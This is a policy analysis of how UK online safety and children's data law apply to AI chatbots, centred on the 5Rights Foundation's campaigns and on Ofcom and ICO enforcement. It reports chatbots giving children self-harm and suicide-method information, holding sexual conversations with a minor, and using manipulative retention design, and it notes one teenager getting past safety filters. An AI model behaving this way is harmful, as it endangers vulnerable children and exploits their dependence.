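# The 5Rights Foundation and AI chatbots in UK child online safety law

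## Which chatbots the UK rules cover, and who 5Rights is

The 5Rights Foundation is a charity with offices in London and Brussels that campaigns for children's rights in the digital world. Baroness Beeban Kidron, a film-maker who sits in the House of Lords, started it as a campaign in 2012 after looking into what technology was doing to children, and it became a foundation in 2018. It is named after a list of five rights. The foundation's *The 5 Rights* gives the original five as the rights to remove, to know, to safety and support, to informed and conscious use, and to digital literacy. The current list is privacy, safety, development, agency and participation. The charity counts protection from addictive, persuasive and manipulative design as part of agency, and it wants companies to build such protections in from the start. Its *About us* page states that it has never taken money from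 technology companies and never will.

5Rights played a large part in creating the Age Appropriate Design Code (AADC), a statutory code of 15 standards for online services that handle children's personal data. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2020) credited the code largely to campaigners who insisted on amendments to the Data Protection Act 2018 as it went through Parliament, and named 5Rights as one of the most prominent. Kidron, a crossbench (non-party) peer, led the parliamentary debate. She chaired 5Rights until it announced in June 2025 that Sir Peter Wanless, former head of the child protection charity NSPCC, would succeed her, and she then became honorary president (5Rights Foundation, 2025). Her work in the Lords overlaps a good deal with the charity's, but she tables amendments in her own name and 5Rights makes its own public statements.

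5Rights argues that AI chatbots should have to follow both the Age Appropriate Design Code (AADC) and the Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children use chatbots more than adults, two thirds of whom use them, and that both groups turn to them for companionship. In 2026, Parliament gave ministers the power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services (Winston Taylor, *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act*, 2026). Before that legislation, whether the Act covered a chatbot depended on technical features that a child might never notice.

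### The Online Safety Act's test

The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT's release, but Rei-Anderson (2026) argues in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* that it mostly reflects worries that predate ChatGPT. The Act places duties on three kinds of online service, and it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot is one of these services or part of one.

The first test is whether a service is user-to-user, meaning that one user could encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared. Taylor Wessing notes in a later analysis that it makes no difference whether the other user meant to share the content or whether anyone came across it. Some services are exempt, such as those that carry only email or text messages.

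A chatbot whose users cannot reach each other may still be covered as a search service, which is one that lets people search more than one website or database. A chatbot that returns live results from across the web would qualify, but a shop's chatbot that searches only the shop's own catalogue would not.

The Act also covers providers that publish pornographic images, video or audio, including through a chatbot. They must use highly effective age assurance, meaning checks strong enough to keep children out. These rules do not cover written material, so a companion chatbot that exchanges only explicit text seems to fall outside them too.

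Ofcom put the result in negative form in December 2025. Under Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot is outside the Act if it meets all of these conditions:

- it only lets people interact with the chatbot itself, and with no other users;
- it does not search multiple websites or databases when it responds;
- it cannot generate pornographic content.

Much of this was already in Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). Ofcom wrote it after the death of an American teenager who had grown attached to a chatbot based on a Game of Thrones character, and after people on another chatbot service had made "virtual clones" of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers who had died. Ofcom told providers that group chats with a bot, libraries of user-made bots, live web search and the ability to generate pornography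 would each bring a service under the Act. It added that the Act treats AI-made content that users share on a user-to-user service the same as human-made content. The letter did not list the chatbots that the Act doesn't cover.

A chatbot can be covered by the Act even if many of its replies are not subject to the Act's duties on illegal content and children's safety. The illegal content duties require user-to-user and search services to assess and reduce the risk of users meeting criminal content. If children are likely to use the service, it also has children's safety duties, which deal with legal but harmful material such as the promotion of self-harm. Both sets of duties apply only to user-generated content on a user-to-user service, and to search content (what people encounter in or via search results) on a search service.

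### Four chatbots

The companion app Replika gives its user an AI friend or girlfriend but no contact with other users. Taylor Wessing concludes that nobody else can encounter the conversation, and compares such apps to games in which players never meet. Another law firm, CMS, wrote more cautiously in *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025) that the law may not cover them. If such an app also does not search the web or generate pornography, its provider has no duty under the Act to consider what the companion might tell a 13-year-old about self-harm.

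Ofcom uses the pornography route against AI services. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Novi Ltd over the generative AI service Joi.com, as part of its work on age checks in the adult sector, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*. But this route requires little more than an age check. It doesn't cover a companion chatbot that never produces pornographic pictures, even if the chatbot is dangerous because a lonely teenager has come to depend on it.

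A platform such as Character.AI, where users publish characters for others to talk to, is a user-to-user service because other users can encounter those characters. Ofcom's 2024 letter went further and treated any text, image or video that such a character produces as user-generated content. Section 55 of the Online Safety Act gives this some support, because it includes content that a user generates with an automated tool. The law firm Taylor Wessing thinks this wording covers chatbots, even ones the user has hired from another company.

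Rei-Anderson doubts Ofcom's reading because user-generated content must also be content that another user may encounter, and a private conversation with a character reaches nobody else. In a February note, Ofcom (2026) itself put one-to-one exchanges outside the two sets of duties if they involve no web search and no sharing with other users. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 letter, unless every reply counts as shared because the character is shared. On Rei-Anderson's reading, the Act would cover a clone of a dead child in a public library of characters, but probably not its replies to the person using it.

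The Act covers at least some of what large general-purpose assistants do, because they can search the web. In 2024 Ofcom gave the example of a user who asks a health question and gets live results from advice websites and patient forums; a tool that does this is a search service. It is less clear which answers count as search results. The Act defines these as content presented in response to a search request "made by the user", and Rei-Anderson is unsure that this fits a chatbot which searches on the user's behalf. Taylor Wessing points out that the definition is not limited to copies of other people's pages, so a written summary could count. The firm is also concerned that a chatbot provider using somebody else's search engine may not control that engine, and so could be merely another user of it.

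Figueiredo (2025) reported for the news service MLex that Ofcom had admitted ChatGPT sits in a grey area, and that Mark Bunting, a senior Ofcom official, called the regulator's approach "case by case". One odd consequence of the rules is that a provider might have duties over an answer that its assistant looked up, but none over an answer that the same assistant composed from the model alone.

The last case is an assistant that a social network runs itself, as Meta does. The network is clearly a user-to-user service, but Taylor Wessing argues that the output of an account the provider controls is not user-generated content, whether a person or a chatbot operates the account, and that user-to-user providers only have to act on user-generated content. The provider may have to include the assistant in its risk assessment. But that assessment covers risks from illegal content and content harmful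 to children, and for user-to-user services the Act limits both terms to user-generated content, so it is unclear what the provider would have to do next.

If that reading is right, the result is strange. The network's duties may not apply when the assistant gives a teenager dangerous dieting advice in a chat, but they do apply once the teenager copies that advice into a post, because the post is user-generated content.

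Illegal content raises a further difficulty because many offences have a mental element, such as intent, which a provider must take into account when judging whether content is illegal. The Act leaves open the possibility that a bot's output can amount to an offence, but Taylor Wessing reads that provision as covering the act but not the state of mind behind it. If nobody can attribute the intent to the bot, its provider or its user, there may be no illegal content for the duties to cover. Content harmful to children is simpler in this respect because the test is its effect on the child, whether a person or a bot wrote it.

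### Grok

Ofcom had to apply the test under pressure in January 2026. Grok, a chatbot from xAI, can be used as a standalone service or through an account on the social network X. Reports appeared of people using the X account to undress pictures of real people and to make sexualised images of children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users, and opened and announced a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). X then said it had taken measures to stop the account from creating intimate images of people.

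Ofcom did not open an investigation into xAI. It said on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because of the way the Act relates to chatbots. The same image could be covered on X, where other users might encounter it, but not in the standalone service, where only the person who requested it would see it. Images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet are generally outside the Act unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other on the service. Ofcom said it was still examining whether to investigate xAI's age checks under the Act's pornography rules.

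Progress has been slow even against X, where the Act clearly applied. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open, with no provisional decision after nine months. Ofcom had found that some unverified accounts could still access pornography behind X's age gate in certain circumstances, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports. After X fixed this, Ofcom narrowed the case to the illegal content duties and set the children's duties aside for the time being, without making findings on them.

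Ministers and newspapers called the gap a loophole. Rei-Anderson thinks the word understates the problem, because the whole Act aims to limit the spread of content. Its risk assessments must consider how easily, quickly and widely content may spread, which suits a viral post better than one person's conversation with a chatbot. Simply adding chatbot providers to the list of regulated services might therefore achieve little, and Rei-Anderson also fears that it could push providers into monitoring private chats. In *UK Government takes aim at manipulative digital design practices*, the 5Rights Foundation welcomed the plan to put chatbot providers under illegal content duties but said that protections must go further.

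### The Age Appropriate Design Code

None of these distinctions matters for the AADC, because it applies through data protection law. DCMS's *Explanatory memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* (2020) explains that section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018 required the Information Commissioner to produce the code. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, issued it in August 2020, and it came into force on 2 September. The ICO's *Background to the Children's Code* records a 12-month transition period. The government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) that a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026.

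The code covers "information society services" that process personal data and that children are likely to access. An information society service is, roughly, any service that a business normally provides for payment, at a distance, electronically and on request. The user does not have to be the one who pays, so a free app funded by advertising qualifies. A child is anyone under 18. In the ICO's *Services covered by this code*, "likely" means more probable than not, and the regulator looks at how much the service appeals to children and what the provider does to keep them out. The code applies if children already form a substantive and identifiable group among a service's users, even if the service is not aimed at them.

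A Replika-style companion can meet every part of that definition. It is an online service and it processes what its user types, and the definition does not require that the user be able to talk to anyone else. The ICO's guidance gives examples ranging from connected toys to search engines. Chatbots are not among them, but the definition is wide enough to include them. Ofcom's finding that eight in ten children use chatbots makes it difficult for the provider of a popular general-purpose assistant to argue that children are unlikely to use it. The finding is weaker evidence about any single companion app, whose provider could cite its own user figures.

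A provider that effectively restricts its service to adults does not have to follow the code. Parliament also excluded "preventive or counselling services", so a chatbot that specifically offers counselling to children could fall outside the code, although the ICO treats general health and wellbeing apps as covered. Unlike the Online Safety Act, the code governs how a service uses children's data, so a harmful reply is not in itself a breach. The ICO enforces the code through data protection law, with fines of up to £17 million or 4% of global turnover and orders to stop processing data.

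On 3 February 2026, the ICO opened an investigation into both X and xAI under data protection law. The same day, Ofcom explained why it could not investigate xAI. According to Ofcom, the ICO's investigation covers both the development and deployment of Grok, and examines whether the companies processed personal data lawfully and had safeguards against harmful manipulated images. Ofcom's description does not mention the AADC.

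## 5Rights' case for bringing chatbots under the Online Safety Act

On 25 April 2023, during the Online Safety Bill's committee stage in the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron moved Amendment 2, which would have added a fourth kind of regulated service. As worded in the House of Lords' *Marshalled List of Amendments* (2023), the new category covered any internet service, other than a user-to-user or search service, that met the "child user condition" and enabled or promoted harms listed in a new schedule. Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, and the Bishop of Oxford supported the amendment.

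Kidron chaired 5Rights at the time but tabled the amendment in her own name. The charity did back the package containing the schedule of harms that the amendment relied on, according to Barnardo's *Online Safety Briefing* (2023).

Amendment 2 covered services based on who used them and what they did to those users, whether or not users could reach each other or search the web. Under the Bill, a service met the child user condition if it had, or was likely to attract, a significant number of child users. Kidron thought this too weak. The Bill measured "significant" against a service's whole UK user base, so she argued in the debate that a platform with several million users could dismiss a few thousand children (Hansard's *Committee (2nd Day)* (2023)). Her Amendment 92 would have replaced this test with the definition of "likely to be accessed" that the ICO uses for the AADC.

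Her opening speech did not mention chatbots, but discussed blogs that glorify self-harm, games in which players never meet and immersive technologies that were still taking shape. She also warned against assuming that search and user-to-user services would always be the main ways to reach online content, and the Bishop of Oxford wanted the Bill to cover kinds of service that nobody had yet imagined. A Replika-style companion is a good example of such a service, and Amendment 2 would have covered it if children used it and it encouraged self-harm.

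The amendment would have done less to regulate general-purpose assistants, because it excluded services that the Bill already regulated. If ChatGPT is a search service, the new category would not have applied to it, and it would have remained unclear whether the law covered the answers it composes without searching. The same is true of an assistant inside a social network.

Another of Kidron's amendments, Amendment 125 in the House of Lords' *Ninth Marshalled List of Amendments* (2023), would have treated machine-generated content as user-generated in any of four situations. One was that a user had helped to produce it with a prompt or instruction, "however minimal", which describes nearly every chatbot reply. The amendment would probably have brought Meta's assistant on Instagram under the duties, but not clearly a companion app with no contact between users. Amendment 2 was needed to cover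 those apps.

Neither amendment became law. The Act that passed six months later covers only the three kinds of service. Its definition of user-generated content includes content that a user generates with an automated tool, but it lacks Kidron's wider clause on machine-generated material. Kidron had expected the government to reply that the large "gatekeepers" would deal with smaller services. That argument is somewhat persuasive for a blog, which a child will usually find through a search engine or a social network, but much less so for a companion app that a child downloads and opens directly.

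App stores control access to such an app, and Baroness Harding had separate amendments that would have made them assess and reduce risks to children. Kidron spoke in support. She said she and 5Rights had found that the Apple and Google stores often gave the same app different age ratings, and that they had been able to download a dozen or more dating apps meant for adults on an Apple device registered to a 15-year-old. 5Rights wrote to the ICO about the ratings.

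### The gaps 5Rights named in 2025

In September 2025, two months after Ofcom's children's code took effect, 5Rights submitted evidence to the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2025), the charity accepted that the Act covers some AI services but named four gaps.

5Rights raised only one question about which chatbots the Act covers. It questioned whether the measures that protect children apply to a chatbot that a platform builds into its own service, such as Meta AI on Instagram, since a provider's own AI does not produce user-generated content. The point came from Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law whose work helped to shape the Act. 5Rights did not mention standalone companions like Replika in its discussion of the Act, although they are the clearest case of chatbots with no duties under it.

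The other three gaps would remain even if Parliament put every chatbot under the Act.

5Rights calls one problem "capture". The Act does not list persuasive design as a harm, so Ofcom's codes do not cover the notifications and human-like behaviour that keep children on a service. The charity argues that chatbots with human traits exploit teenagers in particular, because teenagers look for approval from peers, explore relationships and want more independence online. A companion chatbot could hold a child's attention for hours every night without producing any message that the Act treats as harmful.

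The Act also leaves a gap around commercial exploitation, because it doesn't list financial harm. 5Rights gave the example of a chatbot that offers a child poor financial advice. A companion chatbot that charges a lonely child to keep talking would have been a better example. Parliament also had the chance to deal with this gap in 2023, when Lord Russell, Baroness Harding and Lord Knight proposed deleting the Bill's exemption for content whose risk to children came from its potential financial impact.

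The last gap is that Ofcom's measures distinguish only between users under and over 18, so a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old get the same protection. 5Rights bases its objection on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which recognises that children's capacities change as they grow.

Kidron had also tabled an amendment to the Bill with three other peers. Amendment 20 would have made providers assess the risks from their features and business model, including risks that build up over time and risks that differ between age groups.

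5Rights also raised both points, persuasive design and the treatment of all children as one group, in its 2024 response to Ofcom's consultation on the children's safety code. Ofcom indicated in 2025 that it would explore age-appropriate design in later versions of its codes. That September, 5Rights told the Joint Committee that Ofcom's measures still did not address persuasive design.

5Rights pointed to the EU's AI Act, which prohibits systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age if they materially distort the person's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A regulator applying that rule has to examine how a system affects a child over time, and does not need to decide whether any single message belongs to a prohibited category. Proving the distortion and the harm may be difficult, though.

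### The evidence of harm

5Rights told the committee about two American teenagers who took their own lives. Sewell Setzer died in 2024, aged 14. His mother said he had become obsessed with and emotionally attached to a Character.AI chatbot named after a television character, and that he had been able to have romantic and sexual conversations with it. Adam Raine died in 2025, aged 16. His father found that he had been discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months and that it had given him information about methods. Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and had got around the filters meant to direct vulnerable users to helplines.

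Both families sued. 5Rights took the accounts from *The New York Times*. When it submitted them, no court had decided whether a chatbot was to blame for either death, and the charity wrote only that chatbots are "thought" to have contributed.

Both deaths involved services that the Online Safety Act at least partly covers. Character.AI is a user-to-user service, and ChatGPT is a search service at least when it searches the web. In the UK, it would have been unclear whether the Act's duties applied to those particular conversations. The two deaths therefore support 5Rights' argument about human-like design better than they support an argument about standalone companion apps, which are plainly outside the Act.

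The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT in 2025 by posing as a 13-year-old. According to a peer's summary in the Lords that November, the chatbot gave advice on self-harm within two minutes, and within little more than an hour it had also helped with overdoses and suicide notes (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). This kind of test can reveal failures in safeguards but does not measure how often real children have such conversations, and its results apply to ChatGPT as it was in 2025.

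Better figures on use came in November 2026 from an Ofcom survey. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), by the online safety education group Children of the Digital Age, reports that 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, by the trade publication Telecompaper, gives the same 81% for ages 11 to 17 only, so it is unclear which age range the figure covers. Telecompaper also reports that 35% of the children who use chatbots do so daily.

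Among the children who used chatbots, 53% did so for schoolwork or homework and 9% for company or someone to talk to. They could give more than one reason. If the 81% applies to the whole age range, about 7% of children online had used a chatbot for company. An earlier Ofcom report found that 11% of children aged 8 to 17 had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend", according to the technology news site DIGIT. The two reports' figures can't be compared directly to show a decline, because the earlier question was about AI in general and was worded differently.

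Even a small percentage of British children is a lot of children. But the survey recorded what children said they did and, as *Children of the Digital Age* points out, did not measure harm. Some of the 9% may simply enjoy a made-up conversation, and a child who asks for advice about a friend may not think of the chatbot as company.

Ofcom published a discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), alongside the survey. The paper considers risks beyond single harmful messages, which is close to what 5Rights had said about capture. The education group gives the example of a child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle arguments with friends. The child may come to rely on the chatbot and stop talking to the friends, even though every reply is harmless. Researchers don't yet know how common this is or what it leads to.

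### Objections

Through 2025, ministers said that the Act already covered many chatbots. In the Lords on 4 November, the minister said she wanted to "keep away from the idea that AI services are escaping regulation". When a peer asked about ChatGPT giving self-harm advice to a 13-year-old, she replied that the Act regulates an AI service as a search service if it searches the live internet and returns results. But ChatGPT can give such advice without searching, so her answer did not settle whether the Act covered the peer's example.

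A month later, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, was more open to the possibility that the Act had gaps. Hersey (2025), in *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps*, reported that Narayan again said that the Act covered AI services and that platforms in scope must manage harmful content whoever or whatever made it, but also asked lawmakers to tell him about any gaps. Less than two months later, a fairly large gap emerged when Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

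The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free speech online, disagrees with 5Rights more about the remedy than about the law. In *Petition Debate Online Safety Act*, written for the group, Baker and Killock (2025) say the Act would need updating if Parliament wanted to regulate chatbots. They call the evidence on chatbots mixed and still emerging, but find some of it very concerning, especially chatbots' encouraging and sycophantic tone.

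Baker and Killock worry that Parliament would extend the Act with its existing faults. Teenagers might have to show ID or scan their faces to use a chatbot, and some would lose whatever benefit they got from it. Providers might tighten filters that are already too aggressive. Small developers might be unable to afford compliance, which would help the big companies. Baker and Killock base these predictions on what they say has already happened under the Act: platforms have put lawful material behind age checks, small sites have closed, and a leak may have exposed ID photos of up to 70,000 Discord users.

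The objection about over-blocking applies mainly to rules about content. It has less force against what 5Rights says about persuasive design, because a rule against companion chatbots that act hurt when a child logs off would not require anyone to filter a discussion of sex or depression. The privacy objection to age checks is harder to answer. 5Rights supports checks that preserve privacy, but it also wants protection that varies with a child's age. A provider that must treat 7-year-olds and 17-year-olds differently needs to know more about its users than one that only has to separate children from adults.

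ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, opposes applying social media rules to chatbots. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) discusses US bills and accepts that child suicides and other recent cases show a clear need for regulation. But it objects that legislators are reusing age verification, vague definitions of harm and the idea of online addiction. It expects a broad "duty of care" to produce frivolous lawsuits and lead cautious companies to block useful material on mental health or sexuality.

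The point about lawsuits applies less in the UK, where Ofcom enforces the Act's duties and writes codes on how providers can meet them. The concern about overcorrection still applies, as the Open Rights Group's examples suggest.

ITIF prefers parental controls, a signal from the child's device to apps that the user is underage, referrals to crisis services and more research. It also thinks chatbots can help children who have nobody to talk to at night or no access to mental health care. Baroness Deech made this point more mildly in the Lords in November 2025. She had asked ChatGPT how it responds to people who write about suicide, and it replied that it is compassionate and directs them to human support. A chatbot's description of its own behaviour is poor evidence compared with a test of that behaviour, but she may be right that some unhappy people get help from it.

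ITIF shares some of 5Rights' concerns about persuasive design. It objects to rewards that keep children chatting when they should be asleep, and to companions that become "sad" or distant when a user misses a day. But it wants platforms to give parents tools to limit such features, while 5Rights wants providers to make the product safe in the first place. Parental controls depend on parents knowing how their child uses the chatbot. According to 5Rights, Adam Raine began by using a chatbot for schoolwork, and a parent who approves a homework tool has little reason to expect it to become a confidant.

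This also complicates another ITIF recommendation, that laws separate AI companions from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which their makers did not design for relationships. The distinction would spare a shop's customer service bot from pointless rules, but children do not necessarily use a product as its maker intended. Kidron's 2023 test avoided this problem because it depended on children's use of a product and the harm involved, whatever the product's purpose, though it would have left providers less certain whether the law applied to them.

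### Whether Ofcom underuses its powers

Several people who helped to create the Act think the larger problem is how Ofcom applies it. They gave evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November 2026 (*The Online Safety Act*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). The chair began by citing a recent Ofcom report showing that, nine months after the duties to protect children came into force, children were still coming across about as much harmful material as before.

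Sir Jeremy Wright, who was culture secretary when the government published its original plans, said the Act allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take. Damian Collins, who chaired the committee that examined the draft Bill, accused Ofcom of misreading its powers. He believes the Act obliges platforms to look for illegal content proactively, and said Ofcom had denied this in its written evidence. Woods had expected Ofcom to go further without explicit instructions, but said its codes concentrate on things the legislation specifically mentions, such as takedown systems and age checks.

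Kidron, the fourth witness, introduced herself as a crossbench peer who had played "quite a big part" in the passage of the Bill. In the Hansard Society podcast *Beeban Kidron on how Parliament regulates Big Tech*, she also asks how Parliament can make sure that regulators deliver what legislation was meant to achieve.

Ofcom has a partial defence. Its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that staff had spent a year and a half writing codes, and that the regulator can't measure companies against a code or enforce it until the code exists (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026)). In a letter to the Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety suggested making it easier to get court orders that cut off a service's income or block it in the UK (Griffiths's *Online Safety Act* (2026)). Ofcom can currently seek these orders only while a service is still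 in breach. He also raised the possibility of a new power to order urgent interim action without going to court.

A bolder regulator and stronger court orders would only affect services that already have duties under the Act. 5Rights and Kidron were right that the law itself had to change to cover companion apps without such duties.

Ofcom's critics have a better case on services that the Act does cover, and their evidence bears on 5Rights' complaint about persuasive design. If Ofcom acts mainly on what the legislation spells out, as Woods suggests, naming persuasive design in the Act might be the surest way to get it into the codes. But Wright defended a general duty of care because a list of dos and don'ts for platforms goes out of date almost as soon as it is written. A list of harmful design features could become outdated just as quickly. Woods agreed with him that the Act's basic approach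 should stay, and warned that replacing it entirely would discourage companies from complying with the current rules.

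## The children's data code and 5Rights' own design standard for AI

The AADC, the children's data code, already limits some of the persuasive design that the Online Safety Act leaves out, because chatbots often hold a child's attention by using what the child has told them. For example, a 14-year-old might tell a companion app over a few weeks that she has fallen out with her best friend, has stopped eating lunch and lies awake most nights. The app might save this and bring it up in later conversations. Six of the code's 15 standards bear directly on what the provider may do with this information, and 5Rights Foundation cited all six in its 2025 evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights.

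### What the code requires of a companion app

The broadest standard is the best interests of the child, which the provider must consider in every part of the design. 5Rights takes this to mean that commercial interests don't determine the design. But this standard is easier to get around than the narrower ones, because a provider can nearly always say that a memory feature serves both the child's interests and its own. A child may like being remembered, and users who feel remembered probably stay subscribed.

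The provider must write a data protection impact assessment that describes what it does with the data, shows that this is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks and explains how it will reduce them. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), about a chatbot on Snapchat, made findings on each of these four parts. An honest assessment of the companion app would have to consider that a 14-year-old might come to depend on it, because the stored conversations are much of what makes it feel like a friend.

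Under the data minimisation standard, the provider should collect and keep as little data as possible. It could not hold two years of transcripts in case they prove useful, though it might keep a short note about the argument and delete the rest. Default settings must give high privacy, which probably means the memory starts switched off. The provider could object that a chatbot needs memory to work as a companion, and the code is too general to settle that objection.

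Profiling should also be off by default unless the provider has a compelling reason, taking the child's best interests into account, according to the ICO's *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (2025). An app that infers from the girl's messages that she is lonely is profiling her. Privacy and safety conflict here, because the app can only detect that she is getting worse by analysing what she has said over several weeks. Detecting this might well count as a compelling reason if the provider used the analysis for nothing else.

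The standard on detrimental use, which is meant to prevent uses of data that damage a child's physical or mental health or wellbeing, comes closest to covering what 5Rights calls capture. If the app times its messages for midnight because its data show that the girl lies awake, the provider would struggle to defend the practice. The standard is much weaker against an app that sends every user the same pleading message at midnight, because the app can do that without using anyone's conversation history.

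The code does even less to prevent a harmful answer that the app would give to anyone. If the girl asks for a crash diet and the model produces a dangerous one, deleting all the data the app holds about her would not change the reply. Her question is personal data, so the code still applies to how the provider stores and uses it, but the code does not set rules for what diet advice the model may give.

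When the ICO fined Reddit in February 2026, it treated children's exposure to harmful content as one of the dangers of using their data unlawfully. A companion app's impact assessment could therefore be inadequate if the provider never considered what the app might tell a child. But the likely remedy would be a better assessment or an age check, and neither guarantees that the app's replies will be safe.

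### How the ICO has applied the code

5Rights told the committee in September 2025 that the ICO had not yet made clear how the standards apply to AI. It gave the example of training data, arguing that scraping children's data in bulk to build language models would probably breach the standards on best interests, detrimental use, minimisation and profiling. The ICO had indicated in guidance that scraping must comply with general data protection law, but 5Rights pointed out that the code does not mention scraping.

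The complaint is weaker for chatbots that children talk to, because the ICO had already dealt with one. Snap released My AI to paying Snapchat subscribers in February 2023 and to all users that April. In October, the ICO provisionally found that Snap's pre-launch assessment had not adequately covered the risks, particularly to children (*UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap*, 2023). Snap revised the assessment that November, when the chatbot had been open for seven months to all Snapchat users, including about 21 million a month in the UK.

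The ICO accepted the new assessment in May 2024 and found no infringement, but it called the investigation a "warning shot for industry" (ICO (2024)). Boardman notes in *Snap My AI ICO decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs* that the decision explains in detail what an assessment should contain and comments on general-purpose AI and children. A companion provider could learn a fair amount from it about impact assessments, but less about whether it may remember a child's conversations at all, because the case concerned only the duty to assess risks and a related duty to consult the regulator.

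5Rights also complained that the ICO had issued no fines related to the code in the four years since it became enforceable. The ICO had fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 over children under 13 using the platform, but its estimate of their number was for 2020, before companies had to follow the code (The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026)).

The ICO later fined MediaLab, the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590 on 5 February 2026 and Reddit £14.47 million on 24 February. The ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children's privacy failures* (2026) gives two grounds for the Reddit fine. Reddit's terms barred under-13s, but it had no robust age check, so it had no lawful basis for using their data. It had also not assessed the risks to children before January 2025, although it allowed 13-year-olds to join. Reddit appealed,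 then dropped the appeal in December 2026, three months before the hearing (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*). Smalley (2026), in *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine*, reports that Reddit still disagrees with the decision.

These fines are under data protection law, not the code. The law firm Stevens & Bolton explains that the code creates no obligations of its own, but is the main way the ICO judges whether a company has followed the law. The ICO can't fine anyone for breaching the detrimental use standard alone. But it listed both cases under its strategy for the code, so 5Rights' complaint about fines, which was fair in 2025, is now out of date.

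Neither company was fined over a chatbot, but the reasoning in the Reddit case would easily apply to chatbots. Many companion apps could have a minimum age in their terms but enforce it only by asking for the user's date of birth. The ICO regards such self-declaration as easy to bypass. Taking action over the missing age check would probably be quicker than proving that a companion's memory harmed a child.

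5Rights has since shifted its criticism to how the ICO enforces the code. In *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms*, published a month after the ICO's December 2025 update, 5Rights' head of UK affairs, Colette Collins Walsh, called on the regulator to "end piecemeal enforcement". The article states that no service has fully complied with all 15 standards, and then that the ICO has not confirmed any service as fully compliant. The ICO's update supports only the second claim, because the ICO had not tested every platform against every standard. It had looked at 32 social media and video platforms, focusing mainly on privacy settings, location sharing, advertising and age checks.

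The ICO believes it should act where the risk to children is greatest. It was satisfied that it had significantly reduced the risk on the platforms it had selected, and it chose mobile games as the next sector, starting with 10 popular ones. This is a reasonable way to use limited staff, but it does little for a child whose companion app breaks the code now.

The ICO paid closer attention to AI chatbots in 2026, starting with its Grok investigation. In May, an official said the ICO was interested in how chatbots gather and use people's data over time (Brandstätter, 2026, *Personalization of AI chatbots becoming focus of UK data watchdog, official says*). Companion apps depend on this use of data. In October, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reported that ten developers had changed their data practices.

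The ICO is also writing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. An article on the legal site Mondaq says it will include good practice on children's data. The code could give 5Rights the clarity it asked for. In February, Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth* described the timing as unclear. The code still seems to have been pending in November, when Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* included an article on what to expect from it.

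### The Data (Use and Access) Act and the age of consent

In January 2025, Kidron tried to strengthen the law on which the AADC rests by proposing amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. One clause would have made organisations consider that children are "entitled to a higher standard of protection than adults". According to LBC's *Children 'no match' for Silicon Valley billions* (2025), the technology minister Lord Vallance replied that this would put a disproportionate burden on small businesses and others that cannot tell users' ages apart, but he was open to "a more targeted approach". Kidron agreed not to call a vote, on condition that the government considered future changes.

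The Act became law that June with a narrower duty. Section 81 requires providers to pay particular regard to "children's higher protection matters" when they design their services. The duty covers the same services as the AADC, and CMS's *UK data protection* dates the change to 5 February 2026. Stevens & Bolton reads the change as raising the code's standards from regulatory guidance to a benchmark for compliance.

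The narrowing makes little difference for a companion app that children use, because the app is in scope either way. It might matter for training data. A developer that scraped children's posts to build a model, but sold the model only to businesses, would have had to consider children under Kidron's clause. The enacted duty and the AADC might not cover that developer, because children are not likely to use its service.

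The ICO has not yet revised the AADC to reflect the Act. In December 2025 it said it would consider what the Act meant for the code. On 15 May 2026 it added case examples and clearer references to the code's standards to its *Children and the UK GDPR* guidance, but left the code's text unchanged. It did not consult on these changes, presumably because they mostly clarified existing law, as A&O Shearman's *ICO updates guidance on using children's information* suggests. The Mondaq article predicts later revisions to the code, which would have to go before Parliament.

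Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026) explains that section 72 of the Act lets the Secretary of State set the age at which children can consent to online services' use of their data anywhere from 13 to 16. The age is currently 13, and ministers could raise it for all these services or only for some, such as companion apps. They can also make rules on age verification.

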